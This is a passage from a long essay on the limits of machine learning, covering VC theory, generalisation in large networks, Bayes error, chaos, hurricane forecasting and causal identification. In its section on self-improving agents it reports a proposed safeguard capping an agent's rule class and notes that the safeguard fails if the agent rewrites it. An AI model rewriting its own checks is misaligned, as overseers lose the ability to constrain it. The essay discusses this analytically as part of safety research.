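But the derivation uses only the number of rules, so it holds for any other set of 2ᵏ rules. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with arithmetic modulo 19, in which only remainders after division by 19 count. An unknown function takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which takes 0 to 0, but x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits and takes 0 to 9. The first function is one of the 361 of the form ax + b, and the second is one of the 361 cubics of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. A learner who commits to either family before seeing the data gets the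 same guarantee, but one who picks the cubics after seeing the three values gets none, because they chose the family to fit the data.

### Learning without a single bound

Often the chemist doesn't know enough to commit to one small class of rules. Suppose compounds bind when their charge lies in certain ranges, but nobody knows how many. The class of rules with j ranges has a VC dimension of 2j. Allowing any number of ranges makes the VC dimension infinite, so PAC learning is impossible.

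Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed *structural risk minimisation* for such cases. The learner arranges the rules into a sequence of classes, each with a finite VC dimension dⱼ, and gives each class a weight wⱼ, with the weights adding up to at most 1. It then returns the rule with the lowest sum of its error on the sample and a penalty, which up to a constant is

√((dⱼ + ln(1/wⱼ) + ln(1/δ))/n).

If the best rule has three ranges, the number of examples needed depends on d₃ = 6 and on w₃, not on the infinite VC dimension of the whole collection. But the chemist doesn't know that three is the right number, and so cannot say in advance how many compounds to order. Learning theorists call this *non-uniform* learning. The sample size may depend on the rule the learner has to match, but not on the distribution. Sterkenburg recounts in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2025) that such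 learning is possible exactly when a sequence of classes with finite VC dimension covers all the rules.

Hedging in this way can loosen the error bound, but only slightly. Sterkenburg considers a hundred nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100 and equal weights. If the best rule lies in the 25th class, the error bound is a little over half that of a learner that treats the largest class as a single whole. If the best rule lies only in the hundredth class, the bound is about 2 percent worse.

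Bousquet and colleagues use a still weaker standard, holding the distribution fixed as the sample grows. A game determines which of their three rates (exponential, 1/n or arbitrarily slow) applies to a class. An opponent shows the learner compounds one at a time, and the learner predicts each label before the opponent announces it. The opponent may announce any label, as long as some rule in the class fits all the labels announced so far. For rules of the form "binds if its charge is above t", the opponent can keep choosing a compound whose charge is the midpoint of the values still possible for t, so the learner can be wrong every time, forever. A plan for choosing compounds that leaves both labels possible at every step, forever, is an infinite *Littlestone tree*. Bousquet and colleagues proved that the error can fall exponentially on every distribution exactly when the class has no such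 tree.

If a tree exists, the hard distribution follows one random path down it, and each step has half the probability of the one before. After n examples the learner has typically seen about log₂ n steps. The next one has a probability of order 1/n, and its label may still be a coin flip. *Universal Rates for Multiclass Learning* (2023) shows that for every learner, some distribution keeps the expected error at 1/(33n) or more for infinitely many n. A game with growing batches separates the 1/n classes from the slow ones. The opponent shows one compound, then two at once, then three, and must leave every labelling of each batch open. The arbitrarily slow classes are those for which the opponent can go on forever.

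| Possible rules | VC dimension | Sample size known in advance? | Error on a fixed distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All binders belong to one family, and family j has j members (j = 1, 2, 3, …) | Infinite | No | Falls exponentially |
| Binds if charge is above t | 1 | Yes | Falls like 1/n |
| Binds in any finite number of charge ranges | Infinite | Only if the number of ranges is known | Can fall arbitrarily slowly |
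| Any labelling of an endless catalogue | Infinite | No | Can fall arbitrarily slowly |

The chemical families in the top row show that a class with infinite VC dimension can still be learned at the fastest rate. The class shatters every family, so for any sample size, some family is too large to learn from that many examples. Yet a learner that predicts "binds" only for compounds it has seen bind does well on every fixed distribution, because there are only finitely many true binders and the chance of having missed any particular one shrinks exponentially as the sample grows.

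In the charge-range example, the slow cases are those where the truth has infinitely many ranges and the class can only approximate it. In the endless-catalogue example, a learner can memorise its examples and answer "does not bind" to everything else, and its error will still go to zero on every distribution. That guarantee is of little use because it has no rate. According to Sterkenburg, textbook authors Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David doubt that such memorising deserves to be called learning.

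### Why large neural networks generalise

A neural network computes its answer from adjustable numbers called weights, and often has many more weights than training examples. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary image-recognition networks on a standard image collection whose labels they had replaced with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. Networks of the same design did well on new images when trained on the true labels.

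Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* why this was awkward for the classical theory. The networks made almost no mistakes on randomly labelled training data, which suggests that training is not confined to a small part of the enormous class of rules a network can compute. If it were, the error on the sample would be close to the risk, and since nobody can predict random labels, the networks would have made many mistakes on that data. Zhang and colleagues also switched off the usual *regularisers*, devices that discourage complicated rules during training, and the networks still generalised nearly as well.

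The puzzle is harder to explain when the labels are noisy. If the Bayes error is 8 percent, a network that fits every noisy training label has a sample error of zero and a risk of at least 8 percent. The gap remains at least 8 percentage points however large the sample, so a theory that relies on bounding it cannot explain why the risk is still low.

None of this contradicts the VC theorems. A huge VC dimension means that no modest sample size works for every distribution, but a network may still do well on distributions that suit it. We need to explain why a network learns one rule rather than another when many fit the data. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) distinguishes hard biases, which remove rules from the class, from soft ones, which keep them all but steer training towards some. According to the best recent account, the design of the network itself creates a soft bias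 before any training.

A very crude training method draws weights at random until some setting fits all n examples. If a fraction 2^(−k) of settings compute the true rule, about 3·2ᵏ draws are enough to hit one of them with 95 percent probability. The draws do not depend on the data, so the method is in effect picking from a list of 3·2ᵏ rules fixed in advance, and the description-length argument applies. For k = 10,000, about 694,000 examples bring the risk down to 1 percent with 90 percent confidence, regardless of how many weights the network has.

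The results with true and random labels then both make sense. With two possible labels, a random setting fits n coin-flip labels with probability about 2^(−n), so the learner tries about 2ⁿ candidates before one fits. Putting k = n into the formula gives a risk bound of at least 69 percent, which is worse than guessing. With true labels, the bound is much lower if k is much smaller than n.

Several results suggest that k is small for rules that a small network can compute. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that a disproportionate share of a wide network's weight settings compute rules that much narrower networks can also compute. *Deep lifts* (2026) extends this approach to deep networks with continuous weights and to noisy labels. It shows that large volumes of the weight settings that fit the data perfectly behave like settings of a smaller network.

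Real training adjusts weights step by step instead of drawing them at random. *Deep lifts* cites experiments by Mingard and colleagues in which the bias of random weights captures a significant part of the bias of trained networks. It also cites a problem, matrix factorisation, on which step-by-step methods can beat random sampling, so the account is incomplete.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn object more fundamentally that many explanations rely on two claims, that training prefers simple rules and that simple rules generalise, and no theorem supports the second. The random-draw argument does have a theorem, but it works only if a large share of the network's settings produce the rule behind the data. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes a similar point about Mingard and colleagues. Every predictor prefers short descriptions in *some* language, so finding such a preference in networks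 explains nothing without the further assumption that the data also have short descriptions in that language. Images and text evidently do, to a useful degree, but this is an empirical fact about them that the mathematics does not establish.

Large models today also seldom start a new task with random weights. In *pre-training*, a model first learns from a large general collection of text or images, and the resulting weights are the starting point for the new task. Ebtekar and colleagues treat those weights as part of the prior. They measure the length of a description relative to what the learner already has. For example, "Text of Hamlet" completely describes a very long string to someone who knows the play. If a rule takes 10,000 bits to describe from scratch but only 100 bits given a pre-trained model, the number of examples needed for 1 percent risk drops from 693,000 to 7,230. This saving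 counts as learning only if the test cases were not in the pre-training data, since otherwise the model could have memorized them.

Pre-training shifts the need for a prior assumption to the earlier data but does not remove it. Ebtekar and colleagues prove this by applying the no-free-lunch counting argument to whole tasks. If every sequence of tasks is equally likely, even complete knowledge of past tasks is no help in predicting the next. They also give a toy model of evolution, again using arithmetic modulo 19. Every possible function starts out equally common in an infinite population of creatures, and each day only the creatures that return the day's number unchanged survive. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, the survivors all pass those three tests, but only one in nineteen survives a fourth test on a new number. Selection does better than chance only if some functions were more common than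 others in the starting population. In nature some presumably were, since simple chemical mechanisms form more easily than complicated ones.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

A learner that can change its own design can also change its class of rules. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies an agent that makes any change it can prove will raise its score on the evidence it has. The paper's example is a learner that separates points on a line with polynomials. Changing the training method affects how the learner searches but leaves the class the same, while raising the degree of the polynomials enlarges the class. If each increase raises the agent's score, the agent can keep raising the degree without limit.

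By the main theorem, the union of all the classes that the agent could reach under its own decision procedure is PAC learnable if and only if that union has finite VC dimension. The proof applies the classical VC theorem to the union. Keeping each class small is not enough, because a class with one rule has a VC dimension of zero, but a union of such classes can shatter sets of any size.

Wang and colleagues also propose a safeguard. The agent accepts a change only if the new class stays within a family whose VC dimension is capped in advance, and only if the new rule beats the old one on a separate validation sample by more than sampling error plus a margin τ. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the risk by at least τ. If τ is one percentage point, an agent that starts at 30 percent risk, in a family whose best rule errs on 10 percent, can then make at most twenty changes.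 The safeguard fails if the agent can rewrite it, a problem Wang and colleagues raise without claiming to solve.

PAC learning requires a cap on VC dimension, almost by definition, but non-uniform learning does not. For example, structural risk minimisation can learn the class of polynomials of all degrees, which has infinite VC dimension. Any agent that runs on a computer can also learn without a cap, however it rewrites itself. Every rule it can reach is a program with a finite description, and a consistent rule of k bits needs (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. However, no algorithm can find the shortest consistent program in general. Without a cap, the agent also can't state beforehand how many examples it will need.

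Wang and colleagues partly do this themselves. They let the cap grow with the amount of data, which they say gives a separate guarantee for each sample size rather than a single PAC guarantee. They also deny that their theorem predicts failure for networks with more weights than examples. So the theorem only shows where one kind of guarantee stops applying, and an agent without that guarantee may still learn well.

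An agent can still misapply the description-length bound, which requires a language chosen before the data. If the agent rewrites its language afterwards, it can give a one-bit name to whatever rule currently fits. The formula would then require only 369 examples to guarantee 1 percent risk, but that guarantee would be worthless for the same reason as with the cubics.

Testing on fresh data fixes this without any cap on the class. Suppose the agent tests its j-th revision on 300 + 69j new examples and adopts it only if it makes no mistakes. A revision with risk above 1 percent passes with probability at most 0.05/2ʲ, so the chance of ever adopting such a revision is at most 5 percent, even over an endless series. The tenth revision requires 990 new examples and the hundredth requires 7,200, roughly as many as a 100-bit rule requires. This procedure protects the agent from false confidence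 but does not ensure that the agent ever finds a good rule.

### What justifies the prior

If data cannot determine the prior, what justifies having one? This is David Hume's problem of induction. For example, the fact that the sun has always risen does not logically imply that it will rise tomorrow.

Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald argue in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) that a general learning method should not have to contain its own assumptions. For example, the method "return the rule in the class with the fewest mistakes" takes two inputs, the data and a class of rules. It provably comes close to the best rule in any class of finite VC dimension. The no-free-lunch theorem applies once someone has fixed the class. We can therefore justify the method relative to a class, but we can't justify the class in every possible world.

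Sterkenburg (2024) derives from this a qualified defence of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simplicity. Classes with a lower VC dimension have stronger guarantees, so a learner should choose as small a class as its knowledge allows. The argument does not assume that the truth is simple. Simplicity here is a property of the class, and the individual rules in it can be arbitrarily complicated. Daniel Herrmann raised this point as an objection, with an "Anti-Occam algorithm" that picks from a small set of complicated rules and gets the same guarantee.

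Other critics think this leaves out what matters. Pedro Domingos objected that, under the theory, a small class helps only if "by good fortune" it contains a good rule, and that the theory offers no help in finding such a class. John Norton holds that simplicity in induction is a stand-in for facts about the subject. On his view, fitting low-degree curves first works if and only if the processes being studied produce low-degree curves. Kevin Kelly objects that the whole framework is about predicting more cases from the same source, whereas scientists look for true theories and then act on them, which changes the source.

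Sterkenburg accepts much of this but replies to Norton that a strategy can be sensible without relying on a belief about what the world is like. Structural risk minimisation gains a good deal if the truth lies early in the chosen sequence and loses about 2 percent if it doesn't, so the learner need not believe that the truth lies early. This seems right, but the learner still has to choose the sequence, and a badly chosen one puts every useful rule near the end.

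The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), revised in 2026, describes a tradition that gets a little further by requiring only that a learner eventually settle on the right answer. Nelson Goodman called an emerald "grue" if it is green and examined before some date, or blue and not examined before then. Every green emerald seen so far supports "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". Suppose either all emeralds are green, or they are all grue for some date. A person who keeps to "green" until a blue emerald turns up will end with the right answer in every such world. A person who always predicts that the change is about to come will never settle on "green", even if all emeralds are green. The argument does not assume that green is more likely, and it works equally well in a language that has "grue" as a basic word. But it depends on the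 list of possible worlds, and it gives no date by which the learner will reach the right answer.

Ebtekar and colleagues want a single prior that suits every purpose, and propose favouring the rules that are easiest to reach from the information a learner already has. Their ideal predictor, a version of Solomonoff induction (a weighted mix of all computer programs), does worse than a rival only to the extent that the rival's program contains extra information about the data. The paper *Solomonoff induction* argues that no method is universal, because this prior is also a restrictive assumption that nobody has strictly justified. The two positions are closer than they sound, since a prior based on what the learner already knows depends on where the learner starts.

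A wrong assumption is less dangerous if it can be detected. With 20,500 compounds, all 3.5 billion of the chemist's rules probably have sample errors within 2.5 percentage points of their risks. If even the best rule errs on 30 percent of compounds, the chemist will see at least 27 percent errors in the sample and can look for a better class of rules. A large network's training error does not reveal a wrong assumption in this way, because the network can fit its training data even when there is nothing to learn. Its owner has to test it on compounds that were not used in training, and about 2,950 of them are enough to measure the risk of one finished rule to within 2.5 points. Both checks assume that future compounds come from the same source as past ones, which no sample of past compounds can test.

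## Noise, chaos and the error that remains

We can calculate the Bayes error from the chance of each label given the inputs. Let η(x) be the probability that a compound with inputs x binds. The best prediction for x is "binds" if η(x) is above one half and "does not bind" otherwise. This prediction is wrong with probability min(η(x), 1 − η(x)), and the Bayes error is the average of that quantity over the source of compounds:

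Bayes error = E[min(η(x), 1 − η(x))].

Suppose the chemist records only a compound's charge, at three levels.

| Charge | Share of compounds | Chance of binding | Best prediction | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 2% | Does not bind | 1 point |
| Medium | 30% | 10% | Does not bind | 3 points |
| High | 20% | 80% | Binds | 4 points |

The Bayes error is 8 percent. Data on a million more compounds would make the estimates of the three chances of binding more precise, but the best prediction at each level and its error would stay the same.

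Now the chemist also records handedness. Of the high-charge compounds, four fifths are right-handed and bind 98 percent of the time, while the left-handed fifth bind 8 percent of the time. The best prediction for the left-handed ones changes to "does not bind". The high-charge group then contributes 0.64 percentage points of error instead of 4, so the Bayes error drops to 4.64 percent.

A new input lowers the Bayes error only if it changes some prediction. Among medium-charge compounds, handedness might also matter, with 12 percent of the right-handed ones binding and 2 percent of the left-handed ones. But "does not bind" is still the best guess for both, so this group still contributes 3 points to the error. A new input can never raise the Bayes error, because the chemist can ignore it.

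### The price of an answer

Noise determines how many observations it takes to answer a question about a fixed fact. For a choice between two hypotheses, an argument by the statistician Lucien Le Cam gives a minimum number of observations that holds for every method.

Take the two coins from earlier, with chances of heads of 0.49 and 0.51. A method tosses the unknown coin n times and then names it. Let A be the set of outcomes after which it answers "0.51", and let P₀ and P₁ be the probabilities of outcomes under the 0.49 coin and the 0.51 coin. The method is wrong about the first coin with probability P₀(A) and about the second with probability 1 − P₁(A). These add up to 1 − (P₁(A) − P₀(A)). The difference in brackets is at most the *total variation distance*, TV, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two coins give to any one set of outcomes. Therefore

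error with the 0.49 coin + error with the 0.51 coin ≥ 1 − TV.

Every method is a choice of A, or a random mixture of such choices, so the bound applies to all of them. To keep both error rates at or below 5 percent, TV must be at least 0.9.

The best choice of A is "more heads than tails". With the 0.51 coin, the expected number of heads is 0.01n above half, and the standard deviation is about 0.5√n. The average result is therefore 0.02√n standard deviations away from a mistake. A normally distributed quantity falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean 5 percent of the time, so we need 0.02√n = 1.645, which gives the earlier figure of about 6,800 tosses. After 1,000 tosses, even the best method is wrong about 26 percent of the time. (A method that may stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough needs only about 3,300 tosses on average, though an unlucky run can take much longer.)

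In harder problems, nobody can calculate TV exactly, so a rougher bound is needed. Pinsker's inequality, for example, limits TV using the average evidence from one toss. For these coins it gives a lower bound of 2,025 tosses, which is valid but less than a third of the number actually needed.

If the binding test has normally distributed noise of 0.3 log units, the chemist likewise needs 25 repeat measurements to tell a compound 0.1 units above the cut-off from one 0.1 units below it, again with 5 percent error each way. At half that distance from the cut-off, the chemist needs 98. These figures assume that the errors are independent and average out to zero. Repeating the measurement does not remove the error from a badly calibrated instrument.

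Fano's inequality, named after the information theorist Robert Fano, deals with many hypotheses at once. If M hypotheses are equally likely, and the data carry I bits of information about which one is true, then for every method

probability of error ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M.

Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 candidate rules is true, and that noise flips each yes-or-no test result 11 percent of the time. Each result then carries at most half a bit of information. Identifying the true rule with certainty would take log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Identifying it with at most a 5 percent chance of error takes at least 8.5 bits, and so at least 17 tests. If noise flips 49 percent of the results, each carries less than 0.0003 bits, and the minimum rises to about 29,500 tests. These minimums hold even if the experimenter chooses each test based on the earlier results.

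Le Cam's argument limits how reliably anyone can tell two hypotheses apart when their data overlap. Fano's inequality applies to picking one hypothesis out of many, and limits how reliably anyone can do so when the data carry little information about which is true. It is useless with only two hypotheses, because its lower bound on the probability of error is then never above zero. Le Cam's argument works in that case, but it doesn't account for how many other hypotheses there might be.

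### Seeing the floor from outside

If a model's error on new cases levels off at 15 percent, the Bayes error is at most 15 percent, but it could be lower. A lower limit is harder to get, because a deterministic but complicated labelling can look just like noise, as in the work of Ben-David and colleagues.

The chemist can bound the Bayes error by comparing compounds that share the same recorded inputs. Suppose the chemist picks compounds at random and finds, for each, a different compound with the same inputs. The expected share of pairs with different labels, D, is the average of 2η(1 − η), and the Bayes error lies between D/2 and D. For the compounds in the table, D is 13.8 percent, so the Bayes error is between 6.9 and 13.8 percent. Testing the same compound twice is not enough, because that reveals noise in the test but not a missing input such as handedness. If the inputs are so detailed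 that no two compounds share them, there are no pairs to compare, and the chemist has to assume something about how similar compounds behave.

*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) separates irreducible error from measurement error and learning error, and points out that learning curves need not be continuous. A long flat stretch in a curve is therefore weak evidence that the error cannot fall further.

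Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, derive a partial correction for finite data. They study financial forecasts, where the outcome is a number made up of a predictable part and noise. They measure success by R², the share of the outcome's variation that the forecasts account for. R² is negative if the forecasts do worse than always predicting zero.

Many forecasting methods take a weighted sum of past outcomes, which brings the noise in those outcomes into the forecast. Say a forecaster predicts each value as the average of the last four. If the series is pure noise with variance σ², the forecast adds σ²/4 to the unavoidable σ², and R² comes out at −25 percent. If the forecaster sees −5 percent instead, some of the series must be predictable. More generally, let L, the *limits-to-learning gap*, be the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the test period.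 With enough data, and under some technical conditions,

true R² ≥ (observed R² + L)/(1 + L).

For the average of four, L is 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25. In slides with the same title, Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2026) use these values, an L of 0.25 and an observed R² of −5 percent, to get a true R² of at least 16 percent. L does not depend on what the forecaster is trying to predict. It tends to be large when a model has more adjustable numbers than observations.

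Chen and colleagues applied this to 14 monthly series on US shares, bonds and inflation. They turned the series into as many as 20,000 random nonlinear features, fitted models on data from 1933 to 1989 and tested them on data from 1990 to 2024. They used two types of feature, and each gave a separate lower bound.

| Series | Lower bounds on true R² | Best R² achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Stock market return | 9% and 19% | 2% |
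| Treasury bill rate | 10% and 0% | 10% |
| Dividends relative to earnings | 67% and 41% | 42% |
| Inflation | 0% and 0% | 0% |

Chen and colleagues first rescaled the series in the table and removed the part of each value that the previous month's value predicts. The updated bounds for the stock market in the 2026 slides are 6 and 20 percent, compared with 3 percent achieved.

In simulations where Chen and colleagues knew the true R², the 95 percent lower bound always stayed below it. But the theorem assumes that the noise is independent from month to month and has a constant variance, which real financial data satisfy only roughly, even after rescaling. The published bounds are also the highest found over many model sizes, so the real confidence is probably below 95 percent. The Treasury bill result is fairly convincing because a model actually reached the bound. The stock market result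 is much less so, since nothing has come close to it. (Two of the three researchers work for or advise AQR, an investment firm.)

Even if every figure is right, the correction can show that the noise is smaller than a model's poor performance suggests, but not that any of the remaining error is irreducible.

### The constant in a scaling law

A similar problem affects the "irreducible" term in scaling laws for language models. These models predict the next word of a text, or more exactly the next token, which is a word or part of one. Their error, called the loss, is the average surprise at the word that actually comes next. Researchers train models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fit a curve such as

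loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ,

where N is the number of weights, D is now the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants chosen to fit the results. E is what would remain if N and D were infinite. People often read it as the uncertainty of language itself, which would make it the counterpart of Bayes error.

Nobody has trained an infinite model, so E comes from extending the curve far beyond the data. In an invented example, D is in billions of words and N is so large that its term vanishes. One curve is 1.7 + 1/D^0.3 and the other is 1.5 + 1.184/D^0.217. From 1 billion to 100 billion words, the two never differ by more than 0.02, which small random differences between training runs could hide, even though their values of E are 1.7 and 1.5.

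The estimate also assumes that the same formula holds all the way to infinity. It is specific to one collection of text, one family of models and one set of inputs. A model that receives more of the preceding text has additional input, so its floor may be lower. If a family of models can never learn some pattern, E also includes the resulting error.

Slow improvement makes the floor look closer than it is. Chen and colleagues note that the exponents in scaling laws are often near 0.1. At that rate, halving the reducible part of the loss takes about a thousand times as much data, compared with four times at the classical rate of 1/√n. A curve can therefore look almost flat while most of the reducible loss remains. They also recall that in 2012 a new kind of image recognition model cut the error on a standard test from 26.2 to 15.3 percent. A curve fitted to the older methods could not have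 predicted that drop.

### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting conditions grow exponentially. Prediction fails even when the laws of motion contain no randomness, because any measurement stops after some number of decimal places, and the later ones are in effect a missing input.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, worked this out for pinball. Three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with gaps of L = 5 cm between them (this L is a length, not the gap from the financial study). The ball bounces between them without friction. Compare two paths that approach a disk side by side, a tiny distance db apart. They hit the disk at points where the surface has slightly different angles, and the difference is dθ = db/(R cos θ), where θ is the angle between the ball's path and a line at right angles to the surface. After the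 bounce, the directions of the two paths differ by 2dθ. By the time they have crossed the gap, they are at least

2L·dθ ≥ (2L/R)·db = 5·db

apart. So the uncertainty grows at least fivefold with each bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, it reaches 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one path hits the next disk in the centre, the other misses it. One more bounce takes the uncertainty to 12 cm, more than twice the width of the gaps.

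AI Impacts concludes that nobody, however intelligent, can predict more than 12 bounces, arguing that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from locating the ball more precisely than an atom's width. This limit is too strict. For something as heavy as a pinball, the uncertainty principle allows a precision of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ m, which would make about 22 bounces predictable. Even so, the number of predictable bounces depends only weakly on precision, since measuring ten million times more precisely adds only ten.

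Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that, for chaotic systems in general, the length of a forecast grows only logarithmically with the precision of the measurements. They add that the statistics of chaotic motion often remain predictable. For example, July's usual range of temperatures is well known, even though nobody can forecast the weather on a given day next July.

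The calculation limits how far ahead anyone can predict an undisturbed ball, but not how well anyone can play pinball, because an agent can do more than predict. It can keep measuring, for example. If a camera locates the ball to within 0.01 mm after each bounce, the uncertainty at the next one is roughly 0.05 mm and does not build up. An agent that can also nudge the ball a little each time can keep it between the disks indefinitely. Steering sometimes works without measurement, as with a pendulum that stays balanced upside down because its pivot vibrates rapidly. An agent can also avoid the chaos altogether. As AI Impacts itself explains, good pinball players do this by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming it at ramps that score points and return it safely.

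### Hurricanes

The atmosphere is chaotic too, and people have repeatedly underestimated how accurate hurricane forecasts could become. In 1998, *Tropical cyclone track predictability*, by Leslie, Abbey and Holland, estimated that the smallest achievable error in a storm's predicted position three days ahead was about 120 nautical miles (220 km). By 2016, the US National Hurricane Center's average three-day error in the Atlantic had fallen to about 185 km, from 560 km in 1990.

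Progress then seemed to slow. Landsea and Cangialosi (2018), in *Have We Reached the Limits of Predictability for Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasting?*, found little or no improvement in Atlantic forecasts between 2012 and 2016, after allowing for how difficult each year's storms were to forecast. Using an estimate that small track errors double about every 40 hours, they extrapolated from the 12-hour error and got limits only slightly below the errors of the time. They suggested that the limit was near or already reached, but warned that five years was too short for a significance test. Zhou and Toth (2022), in *TC track prediction revisited*, re-examined the trend and concluded that the prospects for improvement were still good.

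They were right. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), which Cangialosi co-wrote, describes a Google DeepMind model that forecasts global weather and the path, strength and size of tropical storms. On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's average position error five days ahead was 230 km, against 370 km for the leading physics-based system. That system's error reaches 230 km after about 3.75 days, so the new model gives roughly 30 hours more warning at the same accuracy. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones, an advance that used to take about a decade. Its three-day position error is around 100 km, less than half the supposed minimum from 1998, although the storms are different.

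The improvement in forecasting wind strength is especially relevant to Bayes error, because meteorologists had blamed the inputs for errors that a better learner could remove. The new model works on a grid of about 28 km, much coarser than the grids of specialised hurricane models, yet it forecasts strength better than the leading one. Meteorologists had thought this needed very detailed data on the storm's core, which global models lack. Alet and colleagues conclude that the coarse data contain more information about strength than anyone had recognised. Part of the gain came from training on records of nearly 5,000 past storms alongside the global weather data. Google DeepMind says it is still an open question why the coarse inputs are enough.

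The model has not reached the error floor either. The National Hurricane Center's average of several older models still predicts storm strength more accurately at longer range, so the new model misses some information. Its successor, *WeatherNext 3*, also adds the latest satellite observations as inputs and can start a new forecast every hour, which gives errors less time to grow before new observations correct them.

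The results have held up in live use. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, by early September 2026, Google DeepMind's forecasts of storm tracks that season were more accurate than those of any other public model and the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. In October, conventional models at first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. Google DeepMind's model forecast from the start that it would head towards the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

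Chaos still limits forecasts. If errors double every 40 hours, an extra day of warning requires a starting error about a third smaller, and an extra week requires one about 18 times smaller. But the best-known limit in meteorology, about two weeks for forecasts of day-to-day weather, may be somewhat too low. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports that forecasts of past weather remained useful for at least 33 days when an optimisation procedure adjusted the starting conditions. The procedure used the weather that followed, so no forecaster could have found those conditions in time. The same starting conditions also improved a second model's forecasts, though by less. Some of the gain therefore came from a more accurate picture of the atmosphere, and some from adjustments that cancelled the first model's errors.

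## Questions that passive observation cannot settle

Suppose one of the chemist's compounds becomes a drug, and a hospital records who takes it and who recovers. With enough records, anyone can estimate how common each combination of treatment and outcome is, as precisely as they like, but they may still be unable to tell whether the drug works. As with the protein's two pockets, explanations that assume different drug effects can predict exactly the same frequencies, which makes the effect *non-identifiable* from such records.

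Noise delays an answer, but more data can overcome it. In Le Cam's bound, the total variation distance (TV) between the predictions for two coins with different biases grows towards 1 as the tosses accumulate. If two hypotheses predict identical data, TV stays at zero, and no method can do better than guessing. In *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, Molinari (2020) separates this problem from noise by assuming that the researcher already knows the whole distribution of the data, and then asking what follows from it.

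### One table, two explanations

Half of the hospital's patients take the drug (X = 1). Of these, 70 percent recover (Y = 1), compared with 30 percent of the others.

| | Recover | Do not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Take the drug | 35% | 15% |
| Do not take it | 15% | 35% |

Perhaps the drug works, raising the chance of recovery from 30 to 70 percent, and whether each patient takes it is random. The *effect* is the share of patients who would recover if everyone took the drug minus the share who would recover if nobody did, which here is 0.4.

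Or perhaps the drug does nothing. Half of the patients are in good general health, which the hospital does not record. The healthy ones all take the drug and would recover 70 percent of the time with or without it. The frail ones never take it and would recover 30 percent of the time either way. Half of all patients would recover whether everyone took the drug or nobody did, so its effect is 0.

Both explanations produce the same table, so no amount of such data or computing power can tell them apart. If the hospital decided by coin flip who got the drug, the two explanations would make different predictions.

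The records do establish something, as Manski (1989) showed in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*. Let q be the unknown share of those who went without the drug who would have recovered with it, and r the unknown share of those who took it who would have recovered anyway. Then

share recovering if everyone takes the drug = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × q, which is between 0.35 and 0.85;

share recovering if nobody does = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × r, which is between 0.15 and 0.65.

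The effect is therefore at least 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30 and at most 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. Every value in between fits the records, so no calculation can narrow the range without further assumptions. Economists call such an effect *partially identified*.

Before any data, a drug's effect on a yes-or-no outcome could be anywhere from −1 to 1. Even infinitely many records only halve that range, to a width of exactly 1. The remaining range always includes zero, because the records can never rule out that the drug changes nobody's outcome. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried similar worst-case bounds on surveys with missing answers in 1953, but abandoned them because they were so cautious.

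Even wide bounds can refute a claim. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023) applies Manski's result to digital twins, computer simulations of a particular real system, such as a patient. A simulation that predicts 90 percent recovery if everyone takes the drug must be wrong, since the maximum is 85 percent. A prediction of 60 percent is within the bounds, but so are many others.

The bounds can also guide a decision. Giving the drug to everyone could lose up to 30 recoveries per hundred patients compared with the better policy, and giving it to nobody could lose up to 70. Giving it to a random 70 percent of patients limits the loss to 21, whichever policy is better, and also serves as an experiment. Manski (2026), in *Manski Acceptance speech Frontiers Award 18th edition*, argues that economists too often assume they know enough to name one best policy, and calls this habit "incredible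 certitude". One drawback of the habit is that it hides the value of research that would narrow the bounds.

### What an assumption adds

The same table supports quite different conclusions, depending on what the hospital is willing to assume.

| Assumption | Effect of the drug |
|---|---|
| None | −0.30 to 0.70 |
| The drug harms nobody | 0 to 0.70 |
| No patient would have done better with the other choice | −0.15 to 0.35 |
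| The drug acts only through a recorded blood marker (invented figures below) | 0.16 |
| Nothing influences both taking the drug and recovering | 0.40 |

The third assumption rules out an effect of 0.4, even though it might seem to favour the drug. If the drug raised everyone's chances that much, many of those who went without it would have done better by taking it. *A First Course in Causal Inference* mentions a stricter version, in which patients take the drug exactly when it would serve them at least as well as going without. The only people who go without it would then be those who recover without the drug but not with it, so all of them should recover. Since 70 percent of them do not, the records refute this version. The records cannot refute the assumption that the drug harms nobody, because any table is compatible with it.

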